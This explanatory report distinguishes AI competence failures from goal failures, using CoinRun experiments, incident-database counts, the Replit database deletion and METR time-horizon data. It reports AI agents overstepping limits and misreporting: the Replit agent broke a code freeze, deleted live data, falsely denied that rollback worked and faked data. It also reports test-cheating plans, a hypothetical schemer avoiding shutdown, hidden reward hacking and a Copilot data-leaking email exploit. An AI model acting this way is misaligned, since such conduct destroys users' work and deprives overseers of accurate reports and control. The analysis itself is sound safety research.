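# Why documented AI incidents are mostly competence failures, and what that shows about the risk of wrong goals

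## What separates a competence failure from a goal failure?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused, or nearly caused, harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of such events, which its editors compile mainly from news reports and submissions. In most entries where the AI system itself caused the harm, it made a mistake, such as misreading an image, making up a fact or running the wrong command. Entries rarely describe a system that skilfully pursued something nobody wanted.

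Most documented incidents are competence failures, but much of the worry about advanced AI concerns wrong goals. If wrong goals were a serious danger, the collections of incidents might be expected to hold more examples by now. Examples could also be rare because systems have so far been too weak to do much damage with a wrong goal, or because people who run into a wrong goal take it for a mistake. Deciding how much the imbalance shows requires a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart, and the distinction is clear in a video game but rather blurred in a real company's database.

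### The terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment (quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. Both definitions classify events by their actual or potential harm, whatever its cause.

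Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. A fraudster who has a chatbot write phishing emails is misusing it, and the chatbot may be working exactly as its developers built it. The question of competence or goals arises for incidents that aren't misuse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 events involving AI agents, lists 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered.

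In a competence failure, harm occurs because the system could not do, perceive or predict what its task required. In a goal failure, harm occurs because the system competently pursued an objective, or ignored a limit, in a way its developers and users did not intend. "Goal" here does not imply an inner life. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as any task that a model's behavior can be viewed as solving, and the model need not represent the goal internally or want to reach it.

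Goal failures come in three kinds. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used to train or test a system without doing what its designers wanted. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests, which are automatic checks on code. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data, then pursues that goal competently in new situations. This can happen even when the reward is correct. Scheming is covertly pursuing goals that developers or users did not intend. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an undesired goal but behaves well throughout training because it knows that bad behavior could get it shut down.

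The kinds overlap. Shah and colleagues treat the hypothetical schemer as a possible result of goal misgeneralization, since it acts the same in training as a well-behaved model. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a goal can be specified imperfectly and then also generalize badly. When someone can inspect the reward, they can still tell reward hacking from goal misgeneralization, because a reward hacker scores high on it and a system with a misgeneralized goal scores low.

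### Abilities that carry over, goals that do not

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments on the distinction between competence failures and goal failures. It studied agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Earlier research on how such agents cope with unfamiliar situations had mostly looked at agents that stop doing anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues pointed out that an agent can also keep its abilities and use them to pursue the wrong goal. They expect this kind of failure to be more dangerous, because incompetence causes accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can bring about arbitrarily bad states.

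Shah and colleagues describe an agent that shows both kinds of failure. The agent moves through a 3D world and earns reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which it can learn by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as well as before and followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next. This earned it a substantially negative reward, whereas getting stuck or acting randomly would usually have earned 0 or 1.

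Shah and colleagues also tightened the definition of goal misgeneralization by requiring that the system be capable of the *intended* task in the new situation, where "capable" means that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task. Under this definition, an incident in which the system was too weak for its task counts as a capability failure and cannot be counted as goal misgeneralization on that task.

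Joseph Carlsmith draws the same distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), without relying on training and test environments. Suppose a designer wants an AI system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it wrongly predicts which way a stock will move. Its behavior is unintended but not misaligned, because the system was trying to do the right thing and did it badly. Carlsmith reserves "misaligned" for unintended behavior that arises from problems with the system's objectives, and says such behavior is characteristically competent. He compares the two failures to an employee who gives a bad presentation and an employee who steals from the company.

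### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. An agent would therefore have earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still ran and jumped well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

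Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put this in symbols. Let $R$ be the intended reward (the coin) and $R'$ another reward (reaching the right-hand end). Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training levels, $\mathcal{E}'$ the test levels, $\pi$ the agent's actual policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and $\pi^R$ the policy that does best under $R$. Goal misgeneralization is then

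$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

In training, the agent behaves as a seeker of either reward would. In the test levels it behaves like a seeker of $R'$ only.

Armstrong and colleagues also reran the experiment and reported explicit rates. Over 50,000 test levels the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, which sounds like a passable success until one sees the baseline. A crude policy that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got the coin 55.50% of the time, simply by bumping into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the surplus of 3.63 points plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they found it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin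 in plain view behind it. (Their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so the percentages do not carry over.)

A result from Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the coin was not simply too hard to reach, though they were testing their own proprietary algorithm and so had an interest in the comparison. After its initial training, their agent inferred two candidate rewards, got one bit of human feedback on which was right, and then trained on the test levels for another 100,000 time steps, or 0.05% of the 200 million in the original training run. It got the coin 71.70% of the time. A little tuning toward the right goal therefore improved performance a good deal, which is roughly what Shah and colleagues mean by a system that was capable all along.

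Shah and colleagues ran a replication with a different check, in which they made the coin invisible. The agent's reward over 1,000 episodes barely changed, which showed that it had been collecting coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable to find out which wrong goal the agent had learned. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the agent's training method also produces a "critic", a component that estimates how promising each situation is. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The system thus contained two different wrong targets, moving right in the agent's behavior and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

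Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. More practice at jumping presumably wouldn't have helped, because the agent could already jump but had never trained on levels where the coin was away from the wall.

### Two working tests

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to tell the two failures apart. They compare how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the agent is a "device" following fixed reactions. On paths they built by hand in a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the misgeneralizing path came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.0674 for the capability-failure path. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. This makes it impractical for a commercial coding assistant, so real incidents need a rougher test.

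One test is whether more capability, with the same goal, would remove the harm. Richard Ngo and colleagues give the reasoning in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), using an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding. A better model of the world should make the agent less likely to blunder. But if its model of what is rewarding is wrong, the same improvement may make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong thing. Carlsmith's trader stops losing money when its forecasts improve, but a CoinRun agent that gets better at jumping still has no reason to turn back for the coin.

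The other test is whether the behavior changes when someone corrects the system's false belief. The trader sells if it is told that the stock is about to fall. The agent that followed the anti-expert kept following it, even though its input throughout included its past rewards, which gave it the correction.

The capability test is mostly a thought experiment, because developers cannot normally make a system more capable while holding its goal fixed. The training that adds the capability may change the goal too. The belief test can be run if the logs are good enough to replay the situation with one fact changed. It must cover only beliefs about the world, not beliefs about what the user wants. Otherwise, almost any wrong goal in an obedient system would count as a false belief that a clearer instruction would fix. The test could also mislead if a scheming system responded to a correction by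 behaving well while somebody was watching.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the standing directive: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the data. He tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked.

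80 Level quotes the agent as saying that the database "appeared empty", and that it "panicked" and ran a command called *npm run db:push*. The agent said it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, a tool that keeps a database's structure in step with the code, had reported no changes. Taken literally, this account leaves open whether the data was already gone before the command ran, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

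On the competence reading, the agent had an acceptable goal but pursued it badly. It misjudged the state of the database, mispredicted what a command would do and lost track of an instruction. Its false statement about the rollback fits this reading too. According to The Stack, Replit's own quick-start documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, so the agent was wrong about its own platform. The error made its conduct look worse, which would be odd in a cover-up. The AI Incident Database's automated classification of *Incident 1152*, "lack of capability or robustness", is also consistent with this reading.

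The case for a goal failure starts with the days around the deletion. In *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a report from the technology site The Register collected in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin complains that the agent kept hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports. He also described a 4,000-record database of fictional people, and said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do this. On July 20 he tried again to impose a freeze, and wrote that the agent broke it within seconds. This looks like the behavior of a system that aimed to produce an app that *seems* finished and gave little weight to prohibitions. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) supports this reading, describing the agent as fabricating data "to cover up the error".

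The tests give different results for different parts of the episode. The deletion counts as a competence failure whether the agent was trying to make the app work or only to make it look as if it worked. Both objectives required the app's data, so a more capable agent with either one would have left the database alone. This agent presumably would have too, if it had known what the command would do.

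The goal reading seems somewhat stronger for breaking the freeze than for the deletion, but the published evidence does not settle it. If the freeze had no influence on the agent's choices, a more capable version would still have made forbidden changes, only with fewer accidents. The second breach on July 20 looks like a correction that did not work. But the agent may also have been unable to keep track of an instruction over a long session, and Lemkin concluded that apps of this sort offer no way to enforce a freeze.

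Settling which kind of failure this was would mostly require the records that Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain: activity logs, the agent's step-by-step reasoning, and details of the system and its tools. Investigators could then check whether the freeze instruction was in the model's input when it issued the command, and what the database had returned just before. The best evidence would come from replaying the incident many times from the same starting point, giving the agent a correct report that the database is full in one set of runs and a reminder of the freeze immediately before it acts in another. If the reminder stops the changes, the problem was probably memory or attention. If the agent mentions the freeze in its reasoning and goes ahead anyway, that is a goal failure.

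The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted, because it came afterwards, under questioning from an angry customer, and a language model can generate the word "panicked" whatever happened inside it. Reasoning written before the act is better evidence, but it can still mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalizing a model for reasoning about reward hacking led it to hide the behavior. An investigator can therefore learn more from incriminating reasoning than from reasoning that looks innocent.

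We also can't tell from Replit's fixes whether the failure was one of competence or of goals. Masad announced a planning-only mode, better rollbacks and separate test and live databases, and Replit's documentation now describes that separation. Keeping the agent away from live data protects the data equally well whether the agent would damage it by mistake or on purpose.

### Why the two shade into each other

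Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous account of when to blame a system's objectives, and doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. Part of the difficulty is that observers attribute goals to a system based on its behavior, and the same behavior often supports two readings. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknowns, in which it had to ask for the missing values. When given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. They call this a misgeneralized goal of asking at least one question first. One could also say that the model wasn't capable enough to notice that nothing was missing. Similarly, one could describe a skin-cancer classifier that responded to rulers in the photographs as good at finding rulers or as bad at finding tumors.

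A goal can also be partly wrong. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. They still picked up some apples, so their behavior fell between the intended goal and the fully wrong one.

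A single failure can also be both kinds at once. Ezell and colleagues treat incidents as chains of causes, and one chain can include both kinds. For example, an agent may decide on an action because of a false belief about a database, then carry it out because it disregards the freeze. A wrong goal may also show only when a task exceeds the agent's ability. An agent that aims to make tests *look* passed will pass them honestly when that is easy and fake the results when it is not. A more capable version would stop faking results on this task, so the capability test would classify the failure as incompetence. But the agent would still have the same goal, which could lead it to fake results on the next task that is too hard.

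## What does the incident record contain?

The AIID does not sort its incidents into competence failures and goal failures. The nearest substitute is a set of categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects AI risks described in many earlier sources and groups them into seven domains and about two dozen subdomains. Two subdomains come close to the distinction. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers systems that act against what their designers or users want. Its definition lists reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as possible causes.

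### The counts

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gave these labels for 988 incidents. Only about 2% of them arose before a system's release. The 988 made up about two thirds of the database, which held 1,505 incidents on June 17 according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how agents fail the people who use or encounter them.

The system safety, failures and limitations domain had 261 incidents, 253 of them labeled "lack of capability or robustness". That leaves at most eight for the domain's other four subdomains: AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and AI welfare and rights. Even if all eight were cases of AI pursuing its own goals, incidents labeled as a lack of capability or robustness would outnumber them by more than 30 to 1.

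These numbers cover only 253 of the 988 incidents, or 26%, so on their own they can't show that AI incidents are mostly competence failures. The largest domain is misuse, with 283 incidents. Of those, 193 involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and 84 involve disinformation, surveillance or influence campaigns, which leaves at most six cyberattacks or weapons cases.

The share of misuse looks even larger in the AI Incident Tracker, a project that applies the same categories to the whole database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 35% of all incidents to misuse and 22% to system failures. For 2025 alone, the misuse share is 57%. The initiative also reports that systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. In a typical entry from 2025, someone uses a working deepfake tool to cheat another person.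 The tool does what its user wants, so the entry is almost no evidence about whether AI systems acquire wrong goals.

The tracker tags 51% of incidents as intentional, compared with 416 of the 988 (42%) on the AIID page. The MIT definition counts an outcome as intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal, and its example is an AI that people deliberately program to deceive or to show bias. The goal can be the developer's, so the tag is not evidence of a goal failure, even when the AI is listed as the responsible entity. That must be the case for at least 127 of the 416, because only 289 of the 988 incidents are attributed to a human or "other".

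### Bias and false information

Removing the misuse domain leaves 705 incidents. The capability label covers 36% of these, which is still not a majority. Whether competence failures make up most of this group depends on how we classify the 219 incidents of discrimination and toxicity and the 109 of misinformation.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taxonomies that classify why an incident occurred from those that classify what harm it caused, and places the MIT domains in the harm group. However, the domains mix causes and harms. "Lack of capability" describes a cause, while "discrimination" and "misinformation" mostly describe harm to people. The same mistake by a system could therefore be classified under any of these three domains.

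In one AIID incident, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) uses the case to demonstrate a taxonomy of technical causes, and attributes the error to limited training data and distributional bias. An editor could reasonably file the incident under false information, unequal performance across groups or lack of capability. Under any of these labels, it is a competence failure, because the software could not translate the phrase.

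Other discrimination cases are harder to classify. Suppose a face-recognition system mixes up dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people. This is a competence failure, because the harm would shrink if the system got better at recognizing faces. A hiring model that has learned to reproduce a company's past preference for men is closer to a goal failure, because it is good at predicting something its users shouldn't want, and a more capable version would reproduce the preference more faithfully. The toxicity cases could divide in a similar way. A chatbot that fails to recognize an insult lacks competence, while a recommender that promotes insults because they attract clicks is closer to having the wrong goal.

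Misinformation incidents are somewhat easier to classify. All but four of the 109 carry the label "false or misleading information", which the taxonomy reserves for systems that *inadvertently* generate or spread it. Most of these are probably competence failures, although a system that had learned to please people whether or not its answers were true could make similar false statements.

The table shows how much the share changes as each group is added.

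| Counted as competence failures | Incidents | Share of all 988 | Share of the 705 outside misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% | 36% |
| The above, plus false or misleading information | 358 | 36% | 51% |
| The above, plus all discrimination and toxicity | 577 | 58% | 82% |

The middle row is probably the best estimate of the three, though a little low because it leaves out cases of unequal performance. By that estimate, competence failures make up about half of the incidents left after excluding misuse, or somewhat more.

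The choice also affects the number of goal failures. At most eight incidents fall under one label, but there could be many more goal failures if biased hiring models and click-driven recommenders count. If half of the discrimination and toxicity incidents were of this kind, which seems high, there would be about 118 goal failures against the 358 competence failures in the middle row, a ratio of roughly 3 competence failures to 1 goal failure instead of 30 to 1. But in most of the added cases, the system would have hit a badly chosen target, which is closer to reward hacking than to goal misgeneralization.

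### The trend since 2021

The share of incidents that the tracker attributes to lack of capability fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year. The shares of intentional incidents and of incidents caused by humans also rose each year.

The falling share of competence failures is not evidence that goal failures are replacing them or that systems have become more reliable. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in one year, 40 of them competence failures. The next year it records 100 incidents with the same breakdown, plus 60 deepfake frauds of a new kind. The share of competence failures drops from 40% to 25%, even though the way AI systems fail hasn't changed.

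The five largest domains on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page contained 789 incidents in a 2025 copy of the page and 948 in July 2026. Misuse accounted for 126 of the 159 additional incidents.

The trend also depends on whether misinformation counts as a competence failure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* lists false or misleading information as another category whose share of incidents has risen since 2022. If those incidents are competence failures, the total share of competence failures has fallen less than the "lack of capability" category alone suggests.

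A real trend in goal failures would change their ratio to competence failures among incidents that AI systems themselves caused. At most eight incidents have the relevant label, which is too few to measure a trend.

### How good are the labels?

Simon Mylius built the classifier that produced the labels and describes it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). The classifier called a language model, Claude Sonnet, twice for each incident. The first call summarized the incident, identified the harms and assigned the domain, subdomain, responsible entity, intent and timing. The second rated how severe the harms were. Mylius gave the second call only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. The first call, which produced the labels used here, was not restricted in this way.

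Mylius estimated from spot-checks that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human evaluator's. There is little evidence on the accuracy of the domain labels, which this estimate does not cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says on one page that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and promises an article on this. On another page, *How is AI harming us?*, it says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. It warns on both pages that the underlying reports vary in quality and detail.

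Language models are not necessarily worse at this than people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared a different automated assessor with a human panel on two questions. For incidents that matched both parts of a question, the model's results fell within the range of the human results. But when a news story is vague, even an accurate assessor has little information to work from.

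The 2025 and 2026 copies of the AIID page give a rough idea of how stable the labels are. The number of system failures fell from 270 to 261, even though the database was growing. Unless editors deleted incidents, at least nine must have moved to other domains, and more if any new incidents were labeled as system failures. The AI Incident Tracker's *June 2025 Update* (2025) reports that the tool was revised and all incidents were reclassified, which probably explains the change.

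The change is small for the domain as a whole but large for the categories that would include any cases of AI pursuing its own goals. In the 2025 copy, 18 system failures were in these categories, which are all those other than "lack of capability or robustness". By July 2026 there were at most eight, so at least ten of the 18 had moved.

Automated labeling seems to be generally weak on rare categories. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied the MIT taxonomy to 54,386 incidents assembled from news reports. It measured its model with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false labels. For subdomains, the model scored 0.58 when all the labels were pooled but only 0.37 when every subdomain counted equally, so it did much worse on the less common ones.

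*RiskNet* also provides a check on the AIID's overall mix of incidents. Lack of capability was the most frequent subdomain in *RiskNet*, at just under 20% of incidents, compared with 26% in the AIID. But the misuse subdomain of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came second at 18%, compared with less than 1% in the AIID. That difference may well come from the choice of sources, since about two thirds of the news reports behind *RiskNet*'s incidents came from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI.

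Hand coding supports the finding that misuse is common. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar repository, AIAAIC. Two of the researchers coded the incidents and resolved disagreements by discussion. They traced most of the incidents to how people used the systems, and found that malicious use was common. They note that earlier studies of AI incidents of all kinds had not found this, which suggests that the rise of misuse has a lot to do with generative AI.

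Another problem is that the AIID tallies give each incident only one main category. When Pittaras and McGregor had experts annotate 41 AIID incidents and let them list several technical causes, the experts listed an average of 3.78 per incident. Only about half of all their annotations were near-certain. In later annotations on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, which uses the same taxonomy, the most common known cause is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. That label could mean that either an ability or a goal failed to carry over to new conditions, but many of the systems on the page are for driving or face recognition, which suggests that it was usually an ability.

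Allowing only one label per incident favors "lack of capability or robustness", because almost any system that does something unwanted has, in some sense, failed to perform reliably. In an ambiguous case, a classifier can also choose this label without inferring anything about the system's goals. The Replit deletion received it even though the agent had also broken an explicit freeze.

If 5% of the 253 incidents labelled as capability failures were really goal failures, that would add about 13 to the goal-failure count, which is now at most eight. About 123 of the 253 would have to be mislabelled for the two categories to be equal. The labels are therefore good enough to establish that recorded competence failures outnumber recorded goal failures, but the 30-to-1 ratio is not reliable. Mylius later co-wrote *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which argues that current incident monitoring is not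 effective for finding scheming.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry covers AI agents and excludes deepfakes and audits of biased output. It should be more informative about the risk of wrong goals than a broader record, because an agent can act on a wrong goal more directly than a deepfake generator can. To compile it, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidate incidents. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026.

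The registry separates realized harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. The Replit deletion counts as realized harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. The paper on the attack called it a "real-world exploit", but nobody had documented harm to a customer, so Kumar and colleagues recorded it as demonstrated capability.

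This distinction removes most of the registry from any count of harms:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records but only 5 of the 184 cases of realized harm. Half of the realized cases come from attacks in the wild, and 47% from failures that no adversary triggered. The AI system was the agent in 380 records and the target in 69, and in 36 a person acted on its output.

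These proportions depend partly on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved realized harm, but the figure rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded. The second reviewer could see the original labels, so the check on them was not independent. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, and they warn against treating the counts as failure rates.

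The registry does not label the 92 cases without an adversary as competence failures or goal failures, but its other labels help a little. By subtraction, 44 of the 92 involve physically embodied systems, such as robots, that do not use generative AI. Kumar and colleagues describe most of the registry's failures of this type as problems of perception and planning, which are competence failures.

Generative agents acted in another 38 of the 92, and 34 of those cases caused actual harm. The registry's examples of failures without an adversary include destructive commands and posts that nobody had told the agent to publish. An agent might publish such a post because it misunderstood an instruction, or because it gave the instruction little weight. Goal failures could therefore be more common in the registry than in the AIID, making up as many as 34 of its 87 harmful failures, but finding the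 true number would require investigating each case.

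## Could the systems in the record have caused harm by pursuing a wrong goal?

Recorded goal failures may be scarce because few of the systems in the record could have done much damage by pursuing a wrong goal. A face-matching program, for example, could not steal money even if it had learned a goal that favored theft. If this is the reason, the scarcity mostly reflects what AI systems were able and allowed to do, and is only weak evidence about whether training produces the goals developers intend.

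### Four conditions for harm

A system can cause harm by pursuing a wrong goal only if four conditions hold at once. Its behavior must be organized around a goal, meaning that its choices in different situations tend toward the same result and it tries another route when something blocks the first. It must have enough skill to advance the goal and enough time to act before someone intervenes. It must also have access to something that matters, such as money, a live database, a vehicle or a person who will act on its advice.

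Suppose a company trains an agent to keep spending low and rewards it according to the monthly total in the accounts. The agent learns to lower the total instead of the spending, and the easiest way is to push invoices into the next month. The company loses nothing if the agent can't work the accounting software, if it can only make suggestions and an accountant ignores them, or if a manager has to approve every change and rejects this one. But the agent still has the wrong goal, and it would start delaying invoices as soon as it got better at the software, could make changes itself, or had a manager who approved changes without checking them.

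Goal-organized behavior differs slightly from the other conditions, because a system that lacks it has no wrong goal at all, while a system that lacks one of the others could still have one. But systems can be organized around goals to different degrees. A chatbot may have a learned tendency to please that affects each reply separately without forming a plan. If developers give the same model a memory and a list of tasks, that tendency could start to shape a whole project.

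The CoinRun agent skillfully pursued a wrong goal, but it could act only within a video game level, so it harmed nobody when it ran past the coin.

Relevant exposure is the amount of use in which a system had the ability, access and time to cause harm through a goal failure. It is like miles driven in road safety, where we can't learn how well a car's brakes work if it stays in the garage. A thousand sessions in which a capable agent can edit a live database without approval would all count toward relevant exposure, while a million face searches might add almost nothing.

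### Three typical cases

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was driving itself at 45 mph and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It tracked her from then on but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system identified her as a bicycle moving into its path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. Uber had turned off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking and relied on the human operator to intervene in an emergency, but she was looking down toward her phone. The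 NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

The car lacked the skill to recognize people crossing away from a crosswalk and predict where they would go. It had access, since it was a heavy vehicle on a public road. It also had time, because 5.6 seconds is long enough to cause harm when nobody is watching. It even had a goal, in the modest sense that it followed a route. The case therefore counts against the claim that recorded systems couldn't have caused harm by pursuing a wrong goal. A car with no more skill than this one could have killed someone if it had put keeping up its speed ahead of avoiding people.

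The better reason to discount the Tempe case is that engineers seem to have set the priorities that mattered. They had decided when the car could brake, and Fortune (2019) reported that the car wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers. Goal misgeneralization requires a learned goal, so a car whose priorities come mostly from its engineers has fewer opportunities to misgeneralize than you would expect from its mileage.

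The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 is a simpler case. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, face-recognition software matched a poor still from a shop's surveillance video to an old driver's license photo of Williams. Police put his picture in a photo lineup, and a security contractor who had only watched the video picked him out. Police held Williams for about 30 hours.

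The software matched the face incorrectly, and the police failed to check the match properly. Besides lacking skill, the software didn't run for long or organize its behavior around a goal. It compared an image with stored photos, returned its candidates and stopped. It could affect Williams only through officers who chose to rely on it. If its training had given it a bad target, such as returning a confident match whether or not the right person was in the files, it would have produced more false matches, which would have looked just like inaccuracy. But it couldn't have persuaded a doubtful detective or directed the lineup.

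The Air Canada case is smaller and less clear. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother's death, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

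Air Canada's chatbot got the refund policy wrong. It had no access to the refund system and couldn't act after the conversation ended, so it could do little harm beyond what a customer lost by believing it. It is harder to say whether the chatbot was pursuing a goal. One that had learned to tell customers what they wanted to hear might have given the same answer, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A system with a wrong goal can cause this much harm without much skill or time, but it would have needed more of both to cause harm on a larger scale.

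### Skill at long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

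where $t$ is the time a skilled human needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero, and the predicted chance of success is one half.

The figures below come from several editions of METR's measurements. The GPT-4 figure is from METR (2026), the o3 figure is from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the figures for the two Opus models are from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos figure is from METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

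| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values in the table double about eight times in three years. The most recent ones are very uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the task set contains few very long tasks, and for some of those the time a human would need is a guess. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

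The numbers also overstate how well the models would do ordinary work, because METR uses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and compares models with people who are new to the project. It found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different absolute levels. In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

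Company data support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of real two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure was 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. If he is right, agents in 2026 have been less able to carry out a harmful project than the table suggests, though far more able than in 2023.

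### Autonomy is a separate matter

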